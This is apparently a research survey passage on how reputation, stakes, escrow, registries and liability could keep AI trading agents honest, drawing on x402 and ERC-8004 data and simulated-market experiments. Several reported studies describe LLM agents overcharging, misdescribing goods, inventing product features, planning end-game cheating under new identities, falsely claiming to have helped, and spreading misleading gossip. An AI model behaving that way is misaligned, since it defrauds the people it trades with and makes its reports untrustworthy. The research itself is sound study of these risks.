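Evolution's users lost their money to theft, which is a different problem from a trading partner breaking a promise. The threat of lost business deters only someone who wants to keep trading, and a robber never wanted to trade.

Most private systems left this kind of protection to someone else. The New York diamond club could expel a member who did not pay, but a member robbed by an outsider had to rely on the police. The counts of Champagne protected merchants on the road to the fairs, and Ellickson's theory of neighbourly norms assumes that the ranchers' ownership of their land is secure. The Sicilian mafia is an exception. Richman cites Gambetta's finding that it punishes thieves who rob its customers, sometimes with extreme violence. Those customers have to hope that the mafia will not turn on them.

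The argument that private enforcement needs a state behind it is therefore stronger for property than for promises. Vietnamese manufacturers could sell on credit without a court to collect the debt, but they first had to be reasonably sure that nobody would seize their factories. Vietnam added protection for private property to its constitution in 1992, three years before the survey began.

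## Whether AI agents could have lasting identities and something to lose

AI agents have begun to make small purchases. A developer gives an AI agent a budget, and it pays for data, computing power or another program's help without a person approving each purchase. Many of these payments use x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The seller's server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's software replies with a signed payment in a digital currency whose unit is worth one dollar. The payment then appears on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Base, one such blockchain, had carried more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87 per cent were for less than 10 cents. Nobody will go to court over 10 cents, so this kind of trade needs another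 way to keep sellers honest.

The number of payments greatly overstates the trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. It found that 21 per cent were fictitious, with the money going back to the payer or round a closed loop, and another 64 per cent stayed within a linked group of accounts. Trade between independent parties was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) covered three blockchains and attributed between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the likely commerce to AI agents. Hodge notes that his test may miss an AI agent that keeps paying one supplier the same price.

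### Who loses from a boycott

The overseas agent in Palermo kept what he stole and risked his own livelihood. When an AI agent cheats, its principal usually gets the money and is the one who would lose future income in a boycott. The threat of a boycott therefore works only if other traders can connect the AI agent with its principal, or if the principal earns enough from the AI agent's own name to want to keep that name.

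Suppose a firm runs 20 AI agents. Each could steal 10, and each has future trade worth 18 today. If they trade under separate names, a boycott of one costs the firm 18. If they all trade under the firm's name, one theft could cost it 360. Even if all 20 stole at once, the firm would gain only 200, so it has good reason to supervise them. (Medieval towns that answered for their merchants' debts had a similar reason.)

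Few AI agents have such a connection to their principals. Hodge reports that people can declare in a public registry that they own an AI agent's account, but nobody verifies the claim and most participants don't make one.

### News of cheating

AI agents could have much better information than any medieval merchant had. Software can check a seller's record before every purchase at almost no cost, and a single report can reach every buyer at once. A cheat could then no longer exploit the slow spread of gossip, but could still cheat many parties at the same time.

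But a record of payments shows only that money moved, so somebody still has to report whether the seller delivered. The main public system for such reports is ERC-8004, a standard for three registries: AI agents' identities, their ratings, and independent checks of their work. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and on two other blockchains soon afterwards. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating up to 13 May. By then, the registry for independent checks was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains.

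| Xiong and colleagues' findings | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered AI agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated AI agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
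| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Xiong and colleagues identified coordinated reviewers by tracing their accounts to a common source of money. This method may exaggerate the fraud because, as Ling and colleagues point out, an honest company can fund many customers' AI agents from one account. But other evidence suggests that most ratings are worthless. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Only 6.2 per cent of the reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses.

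A single false rating can ruin a good record. The most-rated AI agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. The registry would accept one more rating of about minus 155,000, which would bring the average down to zero. The standard's designers advise users to choose which reviewers to count. They expected a system for judging reviewers, but nobody has built it yet.

Xiong and colleagues suggest several repairs, including using a median instead of an average, limiting the influence of each source of funds, and requiring proof of payment with every rating. Proof of payment alone would not prevent much fraud. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in processing fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and the companies that relay the payments cover those fees. A seller could therefore pay itself and post a rating with proof of payment.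 Xiong and colleagues also propose charging more for ratings that can influence a score more, which would make this fraud more expensive.

### What counts as cheating

Some tasks are easy to judge because a program can check whether a file arrived or whether code passes an agreed set of tests. AI agents could also write a detailed specification for each job, which the Maghribi traders could not do because their letters took too long to arrive.

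Other work is harder to judge. *The Commerce Layer* (Antoine, 2026) gives the example of a coding job in which the program runs but lacks half of what the client asked for. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), an escrow standard published as a draft in February, provides a procedure for such cases. The client deposits the payment, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client.

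The procedure does not define good work. As CryptoSlate notes, the standard also leaves open how to handle disputes and why anyone should trust the evaluator. The evaluator could take a bribe, like the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model. But the evaluator could not hide a trader's whole history, because they control only the payment for one job.

The little evidence of the standard's use comes from trials. In a developers' forum thread, *ERC-8183*, the operators of one evaluation service reported that it was running on a test network and did not yet require a stake. Another post in the thread describes a job with a budget of one dollar. According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, World Chain has adopted the standard in a form that can restrict the client and evaluator roles to verified humans, which would make it harder for a dishonest provider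 to invent its own evaluators.

### The price of a new name

Under ERC-8004, an AI agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. An honest owner can therefore sell an identity with a good reputation to someone who plans to use it to cheat. A cheat can also abandon an identity once its reputation is bad and register a new one.

Put an AI agent in the place of the overseas agent in Palermo. It earns 2 per period, could steal 10, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Losing all its future trade would cost 18. But suppose it can come back under a new name, and buyers trust that name as much as the old one after five periods without work. It then loses only five periods' earnings:

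2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 7.4

Theft is profitable because the AI agent could steal 10 and would lose only 7.4 by doing so. A fee for new names or a stake of at least 2.6 would make up the difference. Escrow would also work if it reduced what the agent could steal to less than 7.4. Without any of these measures, newcomers would have to wait eight periods for work for the wait alone to deter theft.

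The calculation assumes the waiting starts after the theft. A principal could register ten names today and leave nine idle until it needs them. If buyers trusted a name because it was old, restarting would then cost almost nothing. Buyers would have to look for a history of real business instead, and the payments on Base show how easily people can fake one.

Copying makes identity even harder to define. A principal can run the same AI model under a hundred names, or change the model behind an existing name. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an identity should link the operator, the model or software version, the authority to spend from an account, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. A buyer could then see more of what had changed, but only if someone checked that the entries were true.

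### Cashing in a good reputation

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) shows why a trader with a better reputation may not be safer when names are easy to replace. People usually assume he is safer because he has more to lose.

Their model describes a reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, F, is how good the ratings are, and the maturity, M, is how much evidence supports them. Both attract business. In their numerical examples, the volume of business is the square root of F × M. An AI agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 gets a volume of 0.3. With the same level and a maturity of 0.9, it gets three times as much.

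In each period, the AI agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money it is handling and starts again with a poor reputation. A better reputation brings more fees in future but also gives the agent more to steal now.

Suppose an AI agent handles 100 per period, earns a fee of 6 per cent and could steal 70 per cent of what it handles. At a discount factor of 0.9, its fees are worth 60 today, including the current period's, while theft brings in 70. A smaller agent that handles 10 has fees worth 6 and could steal 7. Suppose also that a thief must pay a fixed cost of 5 to restart under a new name, and ignore anything it earns under that name. Theft would leave the smaller agent with 2, so it does better to stay honest. It would leave the larger one with 65, so that agent does better to steal. An agent whose good reputation brings it enough business to grow from the smaller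 size to the larger therefore becomes more dangerous to its customers.

If reputations change very slowly and there are no stakes, temptation grows with reputation when

θ > f / (1 − δ)

where θ is the share of the business that the AI agent could steal, f is its fee and δ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6, which is less than 0.7. At 0.95 it is 1.2. The larger AI agent's fees would then be worth 120, and it would stay honest.

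A stake can reverse the result at the lower discount factor. If the larger AI agent must deposit 20 and forfeits it for stealing, it gains only 50 from theft. Suppose tying up the money costs 3 per cent per period, or 0.6. Honest work then earns the AI agent 5.4 per period, which is worth 54, so it stays honest even if restarting is free.

The stake has reduced the value of honest work from 60 to 54. If tying up money is more expensive, a stake can cost an honest agent more than it takes from a thief. At a discount factor of 0.95 and a cost of 5.5 per cent, each extra 10 of stake takes 10 from a thief but 11 from an AI agent that stays honest for good. Gatta and colleagues find that, when reputations change slowly, this does not cause more AI agents to cheat as long as honest work remains profitable. They leave open what happens when stakes are large enough to make honest work unprofitable.

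They also prove that, among AI agents that are always honest, a larger stake never raises the quality of the work and may lower it. A good reputation is worth building because it brings in business, and the stake makes that business less profitable. So they recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A market could also pay interest on the stake.

A cheat that keeps its old name gets worse ratings but may keep the long history that made buyers trust it, so forcing it to start again with no history usually deters cheating more. This does not make replaceable names a good thing, because the model compares what a cheat has left after cheating in each case. Buyers are worst off when a cheat can quickly recover its old volume of business, under whatever name.

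Gatta and colleagues chose their figures for illustration and have not tested the model on market data. The model also assumes that whoever controls the AI agent compares the profits from honesty and theft. But an agent might cheat because of a mistake in its instructions, or stay honest because of its training, regardless of which is more profitable.

### How long an AI agent expects to trade

An AI agent that makes hundreds of deals a day has little reason to discount the next one, so its discount factor per deal could be very close to 1, which favours honesty. But the agent may have a short life, because its principal can switch it off or replace it with a better model.

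Suppose the AI agent in Palermo has a 5 per cent chance of being retired each period, and its name is retired with it. Its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and a permanent boycott would cost it 11.8, which is still more than it could steal. If the chance is 10 per cent, a boycott would cost it only 8.5, so it would gain by stealing.

A principal can avoid this problem by giving the old name to the new model, much as a diamond dealer leaves his good name to his children. The principal then has a reason to keep the old model honest to the end. But buyers would be trusting the new model because of the old model's record. If they reset the record at every change of model, each model would have only a short future to protect. One compromise would be to attach ratings for honesty to the principal and ratings for skill to the model.

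### Membership

Anyone can join the ERC-8004 registries, but some large companies are building systems that could be more selective. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID helps firms manage the identities of their AI agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides a way to verify that a user authorised an AI agent's purchase. OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that Google donated the protocol in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body whose payments group includes major card networks.

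A platform that knew each principal's legal identity could ban the principal along with the AI agent. A cheat would then need a new company or an accomplice to get back in, which costs more than a new account. Like merchant guilds, the platform could also exclude competitors as well as cheats. We can't easily tell how much AI agents use these systems. Of the four payment standards that Hodge describes, only x402's full volume is public.

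### Willingness to punish

A developer can program an AI agent never to deal with anyone on a list of cheats. It will not make an exception for an old friend, and it usually has other sellers to choose from. A program can also take a cheat's stake automatically once someone has established that he cheated, so other traders don't have to give up profitable deals to punish him.

But a principal who wants the lowest price may not want such a rule. If a known cheat offers data for 8 cents and an honest seller charges 10, a buyer who can check the data before paying saves 2 cents by dealing with the cheat. Greif's merchants had a selfish reason to avoid a cheat, because they would have had to pay him more to keep him honest, but a buyer who makes one small purchase and checks it on the spot does not.

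Victims also have little to gain from reporting. A rating on Ethereum costs 5.5 cents, more than half the price of a ten-cent purchase. On Base it costs about a quarter of a cent, so a developer could have an AI agent report every bad purchase automatically. Experiments are needed to find out how AI agents treat cheats.

### Registration and liability

Several scholars want the law to supply the lasting identities that these markets lack. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare AI agents with people, whose births the state registers and who need identity numbers to use the courts and other public services. Even private bodies such as credit-rating agencies depend on these legal identities. AI agents have none, so a private reputation system for them would lack something modern merchants take for granted.

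In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent registry that ties every AI agent to at least one identified person or company. Software would check each action against the AI agent's legal authority, which its principal could revoke. They argue that existing systems can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their design is untested, and they list AI agents outside the registry as one of its limits. A business could respond by refusing to trade with unregistered AI agents, which would be a kind of boycott.

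Registration helps a victim only if the person named in the registry has to pay. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Principals may still be liable under ordinary law. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

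Cases are harder when an AI agent does something its principal did not expect. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or prevent, and conclude that new rules will probably be needed. Blycha and colleagues think existing law covers more of these cases. Courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have already shown that AI agents can exceed their instructions.

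Strict liability, under which a principal pays even if he was not at fault, would avoid arguments about fault and encourage him to choose and supervise his AI agents carefully. Blycha and colleagues warn that it could discourage people from using AI agents at all unless they have practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

Liability could deter theft even if victims only sometimes recovered their losses. The AI agent in Palermo could steal 10 and restart at a cost of 7.4, for a gain of 2.6. If victims had a 26 per cent chance of recovering the full 10 from its principal, the expected loss would also be 2.6, just enough to deter the theft. For a ten-cent purchase, however, no victim would pay to sue, so the registry or the platform would have to combine many small claims.

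Hadfield and Koh also mention making AI agents legal persons, which could sue and be sued in their own names. A judgment against an AI agent would be worth little unless the agent held money that the court could seize. The law might therefore have to require agents to keep a minimum sum, which would work much like a stake and burden honest work in some of the same ways.

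## What experiments with AI traders show

Reputations and stakes can keep AI agents honest only if the agents, or the people who instruct them, respond to the risk of losing them. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets, using agents that run on language models (AI systems that read and write text). The experiments test whether an agent behaves better when it has a reputation to lose, whether it reports accurately on others, and whether it punishes a cheat who has harmed someone else.

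### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

A car owner often can't tell whether a garage did the repair the car needed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market with this problem, with four sellers and four buyers all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

Each buyer has either a small problem or a big one, both equally likely, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. A seller can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive one after giving the cheap one.

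When the agents traded only once, the market usually collapsed. Sellers whose instructions set no particular goal asked an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, and always intended to give the cheap one but charge 8. Buyers would have lost 3 on average, and none bought. When a rule required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, all the buyers returned. Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI agents cooperated much less successfully than people did in recent one-shot experiments.

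Buyers also returned when the same eight agents traded for 16 rounds. Sellers cut their prices, and most buyers soon entered the market. In half of these markets, buyers could recognise each seller and remember how it had treated them, but not learn how it had treated others, so they could use bilateral punishment but not collective punishment. The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment on people by Dulleck and colleagues. The first figure in each cell is for markets where buyers could not recognise sellers, and the second is for markets where they could.

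| | People | AI agents with no set goal | Self-interested AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 73%, 85% | 77%, 88% | 67%, 78% |
| Big problems that got the cheap treatment | 73%, 64% | 100%, 87% | 100%, 100% |
| Overcharging | 79%, 62% | 62%, 100% | 99%, 95% |
| Average price paid | 5.35, 5.80 | 4.66, 4.63 | 3.95, 4.11 |

Private reputation made the AI sellers only slightly more honest, if at all. The AI buyers could see when their problems remained unsolved, but they still chose sellers mainly by price. Competition then made honesty unprofitable. Sellers with no set goal charged about 4.63 when buyers could recognise them, so they would have lost about 1.4 by treating a big problem properly. The agents also knew that trade would end after 16 rounds, which made a good reputation less valuable.

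The agents' incomes are less reliable evidence than the fraud rates. With reputation, buyers earned more when sellers had no set goal and less when sellers were self-interested. But chance may explain much of the difference, because the reported profits fit the reported fraud only if about half the problems were small in one of these conditions and about three-quarters in another.

The sellers' instructions mattered far more than their reputations. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller, gave the cheap treatment for at most about 6 per cent of big problems. But sellers told to maximise the joint payoff lost money on average, so few principals would choose that instruction.

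### Ratings with and without a stake

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied public ratings, which every buyer can see. Their simulated online market used OpenAI's older GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. A seller earned 4 by honestly selling a high-quality item and 1 by honestly selling a low-quality one, but could earn 6 by passing off a low-quality item as high-quality, in which case the buyer lost 4.

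With ratings alone, sellers misdescribed the goods in an average of 46 of the 357 sales per run, or about 13 per cent. Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim of high quality with a stake of 8. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and would receive the 8 if it was false. Misdescribed sales fell to 14 out of 462, or 3 per cent, and both buyers and sellers earned more. These are averages of only five runs, and the number of misdescribed sales varied widely among them.

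The stake gave cheated buyers a reason to report, since a successful challenge left them 7 better off. It could also remove the gain from lying even if most buyers didn't check. If buyers challenged one false claim in four, a seller who staked money on a lie would earn 6 − 8 × 0.25 = 4 on average, no more than an honest seller of high-quality goods.

Before listing their goods, the sellers answered questions about their plans. With ratings alone, every seller's answers showed an intention to cheat near the end, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and 63 per cent showed an intention to come back under a new identity. But low-quality goods were most common in the first round, before any ratings had appeared, and did not surge at the end.

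In further tests, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and added news of rising fees, a price war or financial distress. With ratings alone, misdescribed sales averaged 7 to 10 per run, fewer than in the main experiment with the stake. So something about the messages reduced deception at least as much as the stake did. Adding the stake almost eliminated deception under rising fees and financial distress, but made little difference in the price war, which reduced honest sellers' profits.

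### Sellers who did not learn from a bad rating

The theory of the boycott assumes that traders connect lost business with their own cheating. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* that AI merchants often did not change their behaviour when cheating lost them business.

The merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogues, in markets of 30 competitors, and could invent features to attract buyers. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the merchants were told to win at all costs but also to be honest, between 43 and 93 per cent of the claims they added were false. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the honesty instruction, but only a warning about lost reputation helped much, and only with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI buyers preferred a listing with invented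 features to an honest one at least 80 per cent of the time.

The platform in this experiment cannot check a claim. It sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that ignores a low rate of complaints. If r is the merchant's reputation, between 0 and 1, and D is the share of buyers who complain, the loss of reputation in each round is

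c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075)

where c sets the overall severity. There is no loss if D is below 0.075. An honest merchant with mistaken complaints from 5 per cent of buyers therefore loses nothing. A merchant with complaints from 17.5 per cent loses 0.46c if its reputation is perfect and 0.28c if its reputation is 0.5. The penalty is harsher on trusted merchants because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine their claims less closely, so that fewer victims complain.

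Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a penalty that counted every complaint. The rule spares honest traders from being excluded because of bad luck, as does the compensation that Harbord describes among the Maghribis.

But the penalty alone barely reduced lying over six rounds. Merchants changed only when they also received a short note after their score fell, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. The note did not mention honesty. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. When it did not, merchants went back to lying once their reputations recovered. A neutral note sent at the same moments had almost no effect.

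Ratings can therefore protect buyers in two ways. They can direct buyers away from a liar, which worked in this experiment even when the liar kept lying, or they can deter lying, which worked here only with the note. A principal who profits from false claims might not want to add such a note.

### What enforcement adds to a promise

A binding contract does not depend on reputation. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this with six models, each playing a two-player game with a copy of itself. The players cross a board of coloured squares and spend a chip of the matching colour on each move. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. A player can promise to spend its own chips on some of its partner's later moves, but nothing forces it to keep the promise.

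Players failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Wyse and colleagues then let players negotiate a contract before the game and had a program enforce it. A player who could not hand over a promised chip scored zero. With contracts, the players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish without help, contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's.

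The form of the contract mattered too. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract written as code, and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language, where another model decided at each move whether the contract applied. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. Players with ordinary-language contracts then made fewer of the extra deals they needed, often citing the contract as a reason not to trade. Bernstein saw a similar benefit from strict rules in the cotton trade, where they made it easier for firms to be flexible in their everyday dealings.

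Arrangements that make cheating impossible also did well in other experiments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games under four arrangements: repeated play, reputation, contracts, and a mediator that could act for the players. When the models played a game only once, with none of these arrangements, they all cheated. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repeated play was much less effective when partners varied.

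Contracts did less well in a larger market. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 traders running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds. From round 51, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until there were 16. The table gives the honest traders' average total gains under each rule.

| Rule added to free communication | Total gain per honest trader |
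|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out the exchange | 1,556 |
| Traders can cut off partners and see public scores | 1,352 |
| An outside regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
| Traders can pay to punish others | 685 |

Negotiating contracts took so many steps that traders completed fewer than a quarter as many exchanges as they did with no added rule. Using the mediator was free and took one step, and neither side could cheat if both used it. The comparison favours preventing cheating over punishing it, because the added programs would have cheated whatever the penalty. Ng and Shen also tested each rule only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

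### Whether AI agents report accurately

Ng and Shen's scores came from the market's own software, which recorded every exchange correctly. Most markets have to rely on what traders report. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such reports with eight models. In their main game, one agent can help another but loses something by doing so, and no two agents meet more than once. Without messages, six of the models never helped, and the other two helped 8 and 36 per cent of the time. When the recipient could publish a comment on how the other agent had behaved, helping rose to between 60 and 100 per cent, depending on the model.

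The comments were mostly fair. Agents usually praised those who had helped. When an agent refused to help, models built to reason at length before answering mostly criticised it, while ordinary chat models mostly made neutral comments. Some comments were wrong, praising agents who had refused or criticising agents who had helped. When agents could also report on themselves, the stronger reasoning models were mostly honest, but some weaker models refused to help and then claimed to have helped.

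Honest reporting was easy in this game. Agents could comment for free and would never again meet the agent they criticised, so they had less reason to fear the retaliation that eBay's buyers faced. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents needed a shared understanding of what a report meant. When the researchers replaced the comments with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the instructions explained which number was good.

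False reports did only limited damage. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that praised each other, accused everyone else and never helped. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, partly because they checked the accusations against their own experience.

In the market with a mediator, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with AI agents that lied more effectively. These agents mentioned real exchanges but added claims nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. Exchanges between honest traders fell by 29 per cent in the first 50 rounds of the attack. Together with many tempting but false offers, these messages reduced honest traders' total gains by 13 per cent. A public record of exchanges would not stop this kind of gossip, because the exchanges it mentions really happened.

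### Whether AI agents punish on behalf of others

In Zhu and colleagues' game, agents increasingly refused to help an agent that never helped anyone, even when it had not harmed them personally. This is collective punishment, but it required no sacrifice from the agents, who kept what they would have given up by helping. Greif's merchants also acted in their own interest when they turned away a cheat.

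In Ng and Shen's market, letting traders spend 1 to take 3 from a cheat produced the worst result of all. Ng and Shen say that each trader left the punishing to others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because traders who never punished should have done about as well as those with no added rule. The traders who could punish were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats arrived. They may have wasted resources punishing each other, or the single run may have been unlucky.

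*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also gives reason for doubt. Its agents played a public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Each round, they chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and one whose members could not. According to Ng and Shen's summary, ordinary models contributed 69 to 94 per cent of what they could, but reasoning models only 27 to 63 per cent.

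However, *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. In its first experiment, models and people acted as unaffected observers who could punish unfair treatment of someone else. The agents' instructions may partly explain why the findings differ, since Ng and Shen told their traders that they had no loyalty to others and that their only goal was their own gain. If so, a principal who wanted an AI agent to help punish cheats could perhaps tell it to, though he would bear the cost.

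### From simulated markets to real ones

In the clearest trial with real goods, AI agents negotiated for 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Each employee had a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents spent a week advertising, bargaining and closing deals without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

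The trial showed that AI agents can bargain over real goods, but it did not test whether reputation keeps them honest. The trial had no ratings, and anyone who failed to deliver would have had to face a colleague at work.

In parallel markets where no goods changed hands, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model to trade for them. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer for the same items, whose median price was $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. This makes enforcement harder, because people who don't notice a poor bargain may also miss some kinds of cheating, and they can't report what they haven't noticed. One agent also invented details about its life, such as moving into a new home. An AI agent's account of a trade might contain similar inventions even if it had no reason to lie.

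Most other tests have used imaginary goods or sellers. Even *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of how AI agents spend money, used small budgets and simulated sellers who shared one wallet. These simulations can show that a rule fails under particular conditions, as private reputation did with GPT-5.1. They are weaker evidence of how often deployed AI agents cheat, because the researchers chose the agents' goals and the profits from cheating. They also leave out the principal, who in a real market could change an AI agent's instructions after losing customers.

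Some newer testbeds model real markets more fully. *BazaarBench* (2026) checks AI sellers' claims against records of who owns the goods, what condition they are in and what the sellers have already promised. *Diagon* (2026) simulates a labour market and, in one condition, removes three agents every three rounds to test whether agents still do good work when they cannot expect to stay long.

AI companies have also released stronger models since these market experiments. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, reasoning models followed incentives more closely than chat models did. They helped more when future dealings were worth more, and mostly did not help when the game had a known end. If stronger models continue in this direction, they may respond better to a well-designed reputation system, but they may also be better at recognizing when cheating benefits them.
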